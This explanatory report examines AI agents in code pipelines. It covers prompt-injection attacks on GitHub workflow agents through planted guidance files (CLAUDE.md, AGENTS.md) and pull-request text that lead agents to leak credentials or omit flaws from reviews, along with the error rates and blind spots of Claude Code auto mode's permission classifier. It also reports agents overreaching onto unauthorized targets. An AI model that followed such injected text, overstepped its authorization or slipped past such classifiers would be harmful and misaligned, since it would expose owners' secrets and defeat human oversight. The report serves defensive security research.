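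Text that steers a model's judgement can still cause an action elsewhere in the pipeline. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) covers 1,033 AI-assisted components that people can add to GitHub workflows, and describes two patterns of attack. In the first, outsiders' text reaches an agent's prompt and the agent misuses its tools. In the second, the text influences a model's output, and a later script acts on that output. A triage classifier with no tools is open to the second attack if a router uses its label to decide whether a change needs review.

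### GitInject's attacks on live workflows

Earlier tests of prompt injection mostly used simulated tools. For GitInject, Isbarov and colleagues ran real workflows on GitHub. For each run, their software created a public repository, installed a workflow, submitted the attacker's contribution, checked the result after the agent finished, and deleted the repository. The attacker could do only what any stranger can, such as open a pull request from a fork or comment on an issue, and no maintainer had to approve the run. The team tested eleven named attacks on five workflows with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They ran each attack five times on each model they tried it against.

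Some attacks applied to several workflows, making 23 combinations of attack and workflow. In 15 of these, the attack worked on at least one model. Attacks meant to steal a credential worked in five of ten combinations, and those meant to corrupt a review worked in five of six. One of another three exposed a list of the owner's private repositories. All four attempts to run up the project's bill succeeded. When a model refused in the bill attack, the project still paid $0.32 for it to read the text, compared with $1.11 when the model complied.

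The attacks came through either the text of a pull request or issue, which the workflow passes to the agent as material from a user, or a configuration file. Coding agents look in the project's folder for a guidance file (CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's agent, AGENTS.md for OpenAI's and GEMINI.md for Google's) in which owners explain how they want the agent to work. Before the agent starts, the workflow fetches the project as it would look after the proposed merge. If a stranger's pull request adds a guidance file, the agent's software loads it and presents it to the model as the owner's instruction, even though nobody has merged it.

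The configuration file gets past the trust boundary in the surrounding software, before the model has processed any of the proposed code. Isbarov and colleagues conclude that the model then cannot distinguish the stranger's file from one the owner wrote. A model may be unable to tell who wrote the file, but it can still refuse to follow its instructions, as two of the nine models did.

One of the attacks targeted only Claude's judgement as a reviewer. The pull request added code to protect a website against forged requests, with a deliberate flaw that could let an attacker learn a secret token by timing the site's responses. It also added a configuration file that placed this kind of flaw outside the scope of the review. Claude said the token comparison was handled appropriately and raised only issues unrelated to security. When the researchers submitted the same code without the file, Claude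 found the flaw.

The researchers could detect a stolen credential with a simple program that checked the repository, but a finding omitted from a review leaves no trace for such a program to detect. So they had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, compare each review with a description of the flaw, and then inspected every reported verdict themselves. A project under attack would have more trouble detecting an omission because it wouldn't have that description.

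### Results by model

The table shows how many attacks worked on each model. It leaves out the attack on the bill and two tests of Cline's agent.

| Model | Text in a pull request or issue | Configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
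| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in the text of a pull request or issue, but only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the attacks in both configuration files. The other seven complied with both, including Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the study, which had resisted all four attacks in ordinary text. Isbarov and colleagues don't know whether capability, training or the agents' built-in instructions explain the difference, and they consider two attacks per model too few to establish a trend.

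The clearest evidence that the route matters comes from tests that used the same content on both routes. Among the seven models that complied with configuration files, the content worked in the configuration file but failed in the pull-request text in 10 of 14 comparisons, and worked in both in the other four. The wording mattered much less. For each route, the team had a model write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks, then tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 configuration-file versions worked and all 20 pull-request versions failed.

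The same two attacks also worked in all five runs when placed in a configuration file on GitLab and Hugging Face, two other code-hosting sites. Attacks in pull-request text failed on GitLab, as they had on GitHub, but on Hugging Face they leaked a token in all five runs and corrupted the review in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate a user's text from the owner's configuration, but they didn't test this. If they are right, Claude's resistance to pull-request text on GitHub depended partly on the software around it.

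Some of the credential thefts would matter less in practice than the table suggests. In the paper's threat model, the agent's token can write to the repository, but GitHub normally makes that token read-only for pull requests from forks. The researchers also changed Google's workflow to run on the more trusted event, because GitHub would otherwise have withheld the project's API key. Google documents this option with a security warning. Corrupting a review requires neither a writable token nor the more trusted event, because the attacker doesn't need a credential.

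A zero in the table doesn't mean that the attack never works. With five runs and no successes, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which the paper uses) is

1.96² / (5 + 1.96²) = 3.84 / 8.84 ≈ 43.4%.

When an attack fails in all five runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 43%. The researchers would have needed 73 runs without a success to bring that limit below 5%. The true rates are probably lower than 43%, because every one of the 54 combinations of attack, workflow and model on GitHub gave either no successes or five. If rates near the middle were common, some results would have been mixed. But an attack that works 2% of the time would fail five times in a row about 90% of the time, so the test could easily have missed low rates.

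In the hypothetical Design A, ordinary errors let 2.8 of the 10 harmful changes through the fast lane. If an attacker could steer the label 43.4% of the time, the total would rise to about 5.9. With a success rate of 2%, it would be 2.9. GitInject didn't test risk labels, so its results may not apply to them. A classifier that receives only the text of a change, with no software that looks for guidance files, would not be exposed to attacks through configuration files in the same way.

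### What the defences stopped

Isbarov and colleagues then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. Four of these steal credentials, four corrupt the review and one increases running costs. They also gave the agent five ordinary review tasks, such as noticing missing tests, to see how much each defence impaired its ordinary work.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that still worked | Which attacks |
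|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | All |
| Don't store the access token in the working folder | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | All four on the review, theft of Google's API key, the bill |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | All four on the review, the bill |
| Remove Markdown (.md) files before the agent starts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | One theft and one corrupted review through pull-request text, the bill |
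| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None |
| Advisory-only permissions | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | All, but the agent can't merge |
| Token, tool and Markdown defences together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | One corrupted review through pull-request text, the bill |
| Those three plus trusted authors only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None |

Keeping the access token out of the working folder is the easiest defence to recommend, because it takes one line and didn't break any of the ordinary tasks. It doesn't protect Google's API key, which the agent's software holds elsewhere. Restricting the agent's tools stopped all four thefts, but it also broke a task that needed to run commands. Neither defence stopped any of the four attacks on the review, since those attacks don't need a token or a command.

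Removing Markdown files stops most of them because it deletes the guidance file before the agent can load it, but it also deletes legitimate documentation. Google's agent can also load custom commands from a different type of file, and Anthropic's supports custom tools written in two programming languages. The researchers did not test these as routes for an attack, but a Markdown filter would not cover them. A more general solution is to exclude all agent configuration that comes from an unmerged change. Cursor already handles its approval policy in a similar way. This is difficult for a project because the agent's vendor decides which files count as configuration and can add more with each release.

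The filter on trusted authors got a perfect score because all nine attacks came from outside the trusted list. It would not stop a malicious configuration file that someone had already merged, or an attack from a trusted contributor's stolen account. It also denies newcomers automated review, which defeats part of the purpose of that review in an open-source project that wants their contributions.

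### Relying on an advisory review

Advisory-only permissions come closest to following the rule that a model should not both judge and approve a change. The agent can read the change and comment on it, but somebody else has to merge it. In Isbarov and colleagues' test, these permissions prevented the agent from merging anything by itself, but all four attacks on its judgement succeeded.

This result partly follows from how the researchers defined success. They counted an attack on the review as successful if the review omitted the flaw, and removing the model's permission to merge was never likely to make the review include it. The test therefore shows that advisory-only permissions leave the quality of the advice unchanged, but not that they fail at their own purpose. A team that limits a model to advice may not expect that the advice can come from the attacker.

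How much this matters depends on how people use the review. A maintainer who reads all the code anyway loses little, but one who reads only the parts the model flagged will look at a few minor issues and miss the flaw. Engineers at Ona would be at even greater risk, because they merge as soon as the agent's approval arrives.

Suppose an agent's corrupted reviews report no problems in ten harmful changes, and a maintainer who reads a change in full misses 20% of the flaws. If she reads all ten, she merges two harmful changes. If she relies on the reviews and reads only five, she merges six, made up of the five she didn't read and one she did. The agent has no approval authority in either case, but its reviews have tripled the number of harmful merges.

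Teams can reduce this risk without giving up AI review. If a change adds or edits an agent's configuration file, a maintainer can discard the first review and run another with the project's existing file. This wouldn't help against instructions in the text of the pull request, which corrupted reviews by three of the nine models. To guard against those instructions, it is safer to treat the model's comments as reasons to look more closely and give little weight to a lack of comments, though the team will then save much less time than it hoped.

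Making an agent advisory-only takes away its power to merge, but the agent can still leak credentials because the setting doesn't remove its access to secrets on the machine where it runs.

### PromptPwnd and Comment and Control

Two earlier reports had shown that untrusted text could steer the actions of agents that companies offer or use. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* (December 2025) described an attack on the workflow that sorted issues for Google's Gemini CLI project. The agent's only job was triage, but it had an API key, a cloud access token and a GitHub token that could write to issues and pull requests. Text in an issue led the agent to copy credentials into that issue. Daelman tested the attack on a private copy of the project with test credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days of receiving the report.

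Daelman wrote the report for Aikido Security, which sells tools that detect such flaws, and some of its claims are hard to check. Aikido says the flaw affected at least five Fortune 500 companies but does not name them, and CyberScoop noted that Aikido was withholding some evidence while it worked with affected firms. Daelman also calls the attack the "first confirmed real-world demonstration" in one place and "one of the first verified instances" in another.

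Daelman also warned about a setting that lets anyone trigger Anthropic's agent. In his tests, this setting almost always made it possible to leak a privileged token. But in GitInject, Isbarov and colleagues submitted two attacks through issues to Anthropic's triage example, which uses the same setting, and both failed in all five runs on each of three Claude models. The two teams used different attacks, so neither result establishes how dangerous the setting is.

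In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published Comment and Control, an attack he developed with two researchers from Johns Hopkins University. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the attack obtained credentials from agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub, and all three companies confirmed the findings. The attacks on Anthropic's and Google's agents started automatically, but someone had to assign the attacker's issue to GitHub's Copilot before that attack could start. Guan calls this the first public demonstration of one injection pattern across several vendors, though Daelman had described a similar pattern in several vendors' agents four months earlier.

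Guan successfully attacked Anthropic's security reviewer through the title of a pull request. In GitInject, all attempts to steal a token or corrupt a review through the text of a pull request failed against another Anthropic reviewer. A model that resists a few attacks may therefore still be vulnerable to others. The fixes were narrow. Anthropic blocked one tool, and Google added warnings to the agent's instructions but left its tools unchanged. GitHub classified the problem as a known limitation of the architecture. Guan argues that Anthropic should have granted only the tools a security review needs instead of blocking one. He says the attack would still work in principle with different text, but he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix.

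Prompt injection has also caused harm outside tests, in a February 2026 incident that ended in an unauthorized release of Cline's software.

### Whether models are becoming more resistant

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of measurements, from a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and hid this from the user in its final answer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It averaged 2.51% for coding agents and 4.82% for agents that used other kinds of tools.

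These rates include every failed draft that participants tried, so they measure how hard it was to find a working attack, not how well a working attack performs. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on the same models, those against Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. Participants found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

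Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers usually know less. But the rates are averages over hundreds of people with varying skill, so the best attackers could succeed more often. The researchers found that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The competition also mainly measured steered actions. Its judges checked for a specified action in 39 of the 41 scenarios, so the rates are weaker evidence about reviews that leave something out.

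Newer models seem to resist attacks better than older ones in the same family. Dziemian and colleagues tested a fixed set of 2,679 successful attacks on old and new models. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that gap may come from how the attacks were selected, since participants had developed some of them specifically against 2.5 Pro and none against 3 Pro. Similarly, the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models tested in GitInject resisted configuration files that the companies' older models followed.

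More capable models aren't always more resistant, however. Isbarov and colleagues cite an older benchmark, BIPIA, in which more capable models were more susceptible to indirect injection. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks tended to succeed less often on models that scored higher on a test of science questions, but the correlation was weak (*r* = −0.31) and, with so few models, could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think the model family and the way its developer trains it matter more than capability.

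On this evidence, models have probably become better at resisting instructions in ordinary text, but progress against instructions in configuration files is uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview resisted those in ordinary text but not those in configuration files. The results also go out of date quickly. Isbarov and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to write their paraphrases, but the newest Claude model they attacked was Opus 4.7.

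The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds of the competition in early 2026 and then in April, June, July and August. Dziemian and colleagues planned to use new scenarios each time. This keeps the test current, but a lower success rate in a later round could mean either that the models had improved or that the new scenarios were harder.

A project also can't count on seeing an attacker's failed attempts. Many workflow files are public, so an attacker can copy them into another repository and try attacks there until one works. Isbarov and colleagues refined some of their attacks in such copies. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would need about 138 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. A maintainer would surely notice 138 strange pull requests, but if the attacker tested on a copy first,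 the project would receive only one, with text that had already worked against a copy of its reviewer.

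## How often a model's verdict is wrong

The third premise of the argument is that a classifier mislabels some cases even when nobody is trying to fool it, so a harmful change can get through without an attack. The best-documented example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code originally asked its user to approve each command or file edit, and users accepted 93% of these requests. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead, so its mistakes take effect without anyone's agreement. The classifier approves individual actions during a working session, not the merging of a finished change, but in both cases a model's verdict can be enough for approval.

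In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most paid plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while non-interactive sessions still started in manual mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Pipelines usually run agents non-interactively, so a team that wants auto mode in its pipeline has to select it.

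### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. Read-only tools and searches run immediately, as do actions that the user's narrow rules allow. Edits inside the project folder also skip the classifier, because developers can review them through version control. The classifier checks everything else, including operating system commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

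The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model instructed to err on the side of blocking gives a one-word verdict, and most actions pass. If the model flags an action, it reviews the same material in the second stage, this time with instructions to reason before deciding. The second stage can overturn a block but never examines an action that the first stage allowed, so it can reduce false alarms but risks adding misses.

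At both stages, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's requests to use tools. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might persuade the classifier that a dangerous action is safe. It also removes tool results, the main way outsiders' text enters a session. In Anthropic's tests, putting this material back made the classifier worse at catching dangerous actions. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

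This design also withholds some useful evidence. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or made it up.

After a block, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code escalates to the user, or ends the process if the session is non-interactive.

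### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions: 10,000 tool requests from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorized while trying to help, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out of the company.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
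| Misses in 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses in 1,000 synthetic leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", since it comes from things agents really tried to do. It is also the least precise. If the classifier missed 9 of the 52 actions, the 95% interval by Wilson's method is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96,

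which gives 0.196 ± 0.102, or about 9% to 30%. The same calculation for the synthetic leaks gives 4.4% to 7.3%, a much narrower range, but for cases that a program generated.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error, and the 52 cases have other problems. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set omits overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage and choose the classifier's inputs. A classifier usually does somewhat better on cases used to tune it than on new ones, so the true miss rate may be higher than 17%.

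In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, if a user asks the agent to clean up a pull request and the agent overwrites the project's shared history, the classifier might classify the overwrite as destructive but treat the request as consent. It may also treat a user's approval of one action as approval of the next similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

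This kind of error would also matter for merging code. A maintainer who writes "looks good, just fix the tests" has agreed to a particular change, but a model that reads the comment as approval might apply that approval to whatever the author pushes next. If approval is recorded for an exact version of the code, as it is on GitHub, no one has to interpret what she meant.

### The same rates in 10,000 actions

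A classifier with a low false-alarm rate can still block about as many harmless actions as dangerous ones, because harmless actions are much more common. Suppose a classifier has a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, and an agent attempts 10,000 actions, of which 50 are dangerous. On average, the classifier misses 8.5 of the dangerous actions and blocks the other 41.5. It also blocks about 40 of the 9,950 harmless actions, so only about half of its blocks are correct.

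That proportion depends heavily on how many actions are dangerous in the first place.

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 4.15 | 40 | 9% |
| 50 | 8.5 | 41.5 | 40 | 51% |
| 500 | 85 | 415 | 38 | 92% |

The classifier catches the same share of dangerous actions in every row, but a team whose agents rarely overreach will find that most blocks are mistaken and may switch the classifier off as useless. The team also can't tell from the blocks how many dangerous actions the classifier missed, because those are among the roughly 9,900 actions that went ahead. With 50 dangerous actions, the interval of 9% to 30% means that between 5 and 15 of them get through.

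In this example, the first stage alone would let about 3 dangerous actions through but block around 846 harmless ones. Adding the second stage allows about 800 of those harmless actions, but raises the number of dangerous actions that get through from about 3 to 8.5. This trade-off could be worthwhile in a coding session, where the agent has to retry once after a false alarm. It would be worse at a gate that controls releases, where a miss does far more harm and there are far fewer requests to check.

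### An independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode, with no attacker involved, on requests whose purpose was clear but whose limits were not. In a typical task, a user asks the agent to cancel a stale job while a colleague's job with a similar name is running alongside it. The 128 requests covered deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing stored files, and they varied in how precisely they named the target. A fixed rule based on the ticket, the owner and the environment determined which targets the user had authorized.

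The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 affected at least one unauthorized target, and auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions (19.8%).

Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that the classifier never received. The agent made 93 of the changes by editing project files, which auto mode allows without a check. When the usual command wasn't available, it often edited the file where the test system listed its jobs or stored objects. Of the 93 edits, 51 were unsafe, and all 51 went through. Anthropic's reasoning about version control works for source code, which somebody can review before it takes effect, but less well for a file that a running system acts on immediately.

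The classifier still missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions that reached it, or 70.3%, and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues explain that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put authorized and unauthorized targets side by side, whereas Anthropic's cases arose by accident in ordinary work. The classifier also couldn't see the results of the agent's searches, so it often couldn't determine who owned a job. It missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the user had named a single target and 77.6% when the request covered a wide range, although some of that difference comes from the mix of tasks.

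The stress test used simulated commands, ran each request once and tested one model as the agent. Another model, Claude Opus, judged whether each action was safe, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. None of these limits is likely to explain a gap as large as the one between 17% and 81%. A more plausible explanation is that a classifier's miss rate depends on the kind of case. A team whose agents work on shared systems full of similar names should expect a higher miss rate than Anthropic's figure.

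Auto mode blocked 49 actions in this test, of which 27 (55%) were unsafe. The share was similar in the base-rate example, at 51%, but that classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions, while auto mode missed 81%. The share of correct blocks is therefore a poor guide to how many dangerous actions a classifier misses.

### The case for making auto mode the default

Anthropic published new evaluations when it changed the default in August 2026. The largest compared auto mode's classifier with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

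The classifier missed 11% of these commands, and the testers missed 86.4%. This is strong evidence that the classifier does better than a person who clicks through prompts in somebody else's project, but careful engineers protecting their own code might do much better than the testers did. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for the classifier to catch than real overreaching, where the hard part is judging what the user agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

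Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. These percentages also don't give the rate of harm across all sessions, and a model graded the harm.

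The other two evaluations were adversarial. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The miss rate across all the attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. On a set Anthropic had no access to, auto mode caught about half the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic had originally improved the classifier by removing information, so this result suggests the source of information matters more than the amount. Facts that Claude Code collects about a repository are harder for an agent or an outsider to distort than the agent's explanation of what it is doing.

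Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection against three Claude models in auto mode. The test ran 72 scenarios 10 times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the upper end of the 95% interval for the success rate would be about 0.5%. If every repeat of a scenario gave the same result, there would in effect be only 72 attempts, and the upper end would be about 5%.

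This test provides little evidence about the classifier, because the same Claude models resisted almost every attack without auto mode too. The average success rate with all permission checks off was 0.09%. That is about two successes in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The attacks were also prepared against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how well the newer models would resist attacks adapted to them. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* recounts that later that month a researcher demonstrated an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that succeeded in three or four of every five runs, though the samples were very small.

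An approval step seems to help under attack. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, tested settings that let coding agents skip confirmations, using the same model throughout. Turning these settings on raised the success rate of attacks from 29.2% to 95.6%, although the agents also completed more of their legitimate work. The settings remove confirmations without replacing them with a classifier, so the result doesn't measure auto mode.

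### Judging a command by its effects

Some dangerous commands look exactly like safe ones. A developer might ask an agent to clear out old build files and recompile, which takes the same short command in every project. What that command deletes depends on a file in the project, and it might remove temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A classifier that receives only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

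*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs an agent's command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment, then runs the command in the original, which has no network access, and records what the command does. It condenses the record into a short report that lists changed files, attempted network connections, output and any reading of passwords or keys. A separate model compares this report with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them; otherwise it restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

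The researchers tested Caper on two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 tasks in which doing what the user asks can cause harm. Some contain planted instructions, while others depend on the agent's own mistakes or on requests that the state of the project makes dangerous. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which a tool does its job but also destroys a file. Each has a harmless version with the same request and command but a safe tool.

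| Approver | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-harm tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own software | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, which use the same surrounding software, agent and approving model. The approving model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, not the one Anthropic uses, so the auto mode figures describe auto mode's design better than Anthropic's product. Chance would not easily explain the differences in harm, since the 95% interval on the hidden-harm tasks is 53.1% to 71.5% for auto mode and 3.4% to 13.5% for Caper inside Claude Code. The intervals for blocked twins overlap.

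Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the hidden-harm tasks and the same command in 3.9% of the paired harmless tasks. Because the commands are identical, it did no better than chance at telling them apart, as expected. Wu and colleagues designed these tasks to expose that weakness, so 62.7% isn't an estimate of harm in ordinary work. Caper's advantage is smaller on SABER, which is less tailored to it.

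A stricter approver would not have solved the problem. When Caper's approving model had the full conversation but no report of effects, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. When a model predicted the effects from the code, harm fell to 3.9% of the dangerous tasks, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. When the report gave the observed effects, the approver blocked 1.0% of the twins. The report added about $0.002 to the cost of a task.

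Caper can't undo anything that leaves the saved environment, such as a message to another server, so it needs the network off. A tool could also run harmlessly during the trial and do damage later. Wu and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to Caper.

Pipelines already do a version of this when they run automated tests before a merge. An approver could also receive a list of the files that a new build script changes or the servers it tries to contact. Observing effects is less useful for flaws that do nothing until someone exploits them, so a person or tool still has to look for those in the code. For example, running the stranger's login fix would show that it accepts valid passwords, but not that an attacker could learn a secret by timing the site's responses.

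### How many defects model reviewers find

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI reviewers find known defects. They took bugs that users had reported in open-source Python projects and traced each one back to the pull request that introduced it. They then gave that pull request to an AI reviewer and checked whether any of its comments identified the bug. Nobody had tried to hide these bugs, so the results concern ordinary mistakes.

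The two best AI reviewers found 33.7% and 33.0% of the bugs in 174 pull requests, and nearly half of the severe ones. They used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, respectively, and each model criticized and revised its own review. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1% of the bugs, even though 78.0% of its comments were useful in some way. A team that judged it by the quality of its comments would think it much safer than it is. Pereira and colleagues conclude that such agents should assist human reviewers and not control merges.

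If the reviewer's miss rate in the hypothetical project were two-thirds instead of 20%, Design B, which reviews everything, would merge 6.7 of the 10 harmful changes instead of 2. Design A, which has a fast lane, would merge 7 instead of 2.8. Reviewing the 694 fast-lane changes would then prevent only about a third of one harmful merge. The fast lane would look harmless only because the reviewer would miss most harmful changes anyway.

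That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because every pull request in the benchmark had already been merged. The benchmark therefore includes only bugs that got past the projects' existing checks and leaves out those that people caught. A model that finds a third of the bugs human maintainers let through could be a valuable addition to their review. On the other hand, the researchers had a model remove bugs that it classified as impossible to detect from the code, which made the benchmark easier. They also didn't test the newest models, since OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.6 by July 2026.

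Two other experiments also found limited benefits. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which tests models on reviews with several rounds of discussion and revision, reports that both existing review systems it tested consistently found few of the defects. In *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), models from different companies reviewed one another's attempts to fix 12 software issues, and the code could then be revised. The review changed no results on a set of hidden tests in 40 completed attempts, and the same four attempts passed before and after it. The paper stresses that this result, from only 12 issues, doesn't show that model review is useless.

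Models do much better on standard security flaws in small test programs. *ABSENTIA* (2026) describes a system that uses a model to look for vulnerabilities in web applications. With Claude Sonnet 5, the system found every planted flaw in eight of nine categories and half in the ninth. Its false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 46%, and in eight categories they were lower than with an older model from MiniMax. Newer models therefore seem to make fewer errors of both kinds, at least on well-known types of flaw. In a large project, whether something is a bug often depends on what the code is supposed to do, which a synthetic test program can largely leave out.

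### Verdicts that follow the description

A model can appear to detect nearly every flaw by objecting to nearly everything, so *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controlling agents, calls for reporting both of a gate's error rates. For example, in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave six models 247 files with a known vulnerability and 250 files in which developers had fixed one. One version of the request was neutral, and another firmly stated that the code was free of particular types of flaw.

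| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Fixed files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, "secure" | Fixed files flagged, "secure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97.2% | 96.8% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 53.8% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 92.8% | 79.4% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 75.5% | 54.9% |
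| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 71.2% |

With neutral wording, Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged vulnerable and fixed files at the same rate, so its verdict did not distinguish them. Opus 4.5 did best, but it flagged vulnerable files only 7.7 percentage points more often than fixed ones. The task was hard because the typical file had about 700 lines and the typical fix changed five. Some of the fixed files may also have contained other real flaws. A model reviewing a pull request has an easier job because it can focus on the changed lines.

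Telling the models that the code was secure made all six flag fewer files. GPT-4o mini went from flagging nearly every vulnerable file to flagging 9 of the 247, while Opus 4.5 barely changed. The models also flagged fewer of the fixed files, and the gap between the two rates widened for all six, growing from 1.7 to 20.6 percentage points for Sonnet 4.5. The reassurance mostly reduced how often the models flagged files, but it also made their flags somewhat more accurate. The statement also named the types of flaw, which may have helped the models focus.

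Even the correct verdicts were often made for the wrong reason. Under neutral wording, the explanations for 46% of Opus 4.5's detections and 71% of Haiku's described a problem unrelated to the known vulnerability. A gate would still block the change the first time, but once its author fixes or explains away the reported problem, the real flaw may pass on the next attempt.

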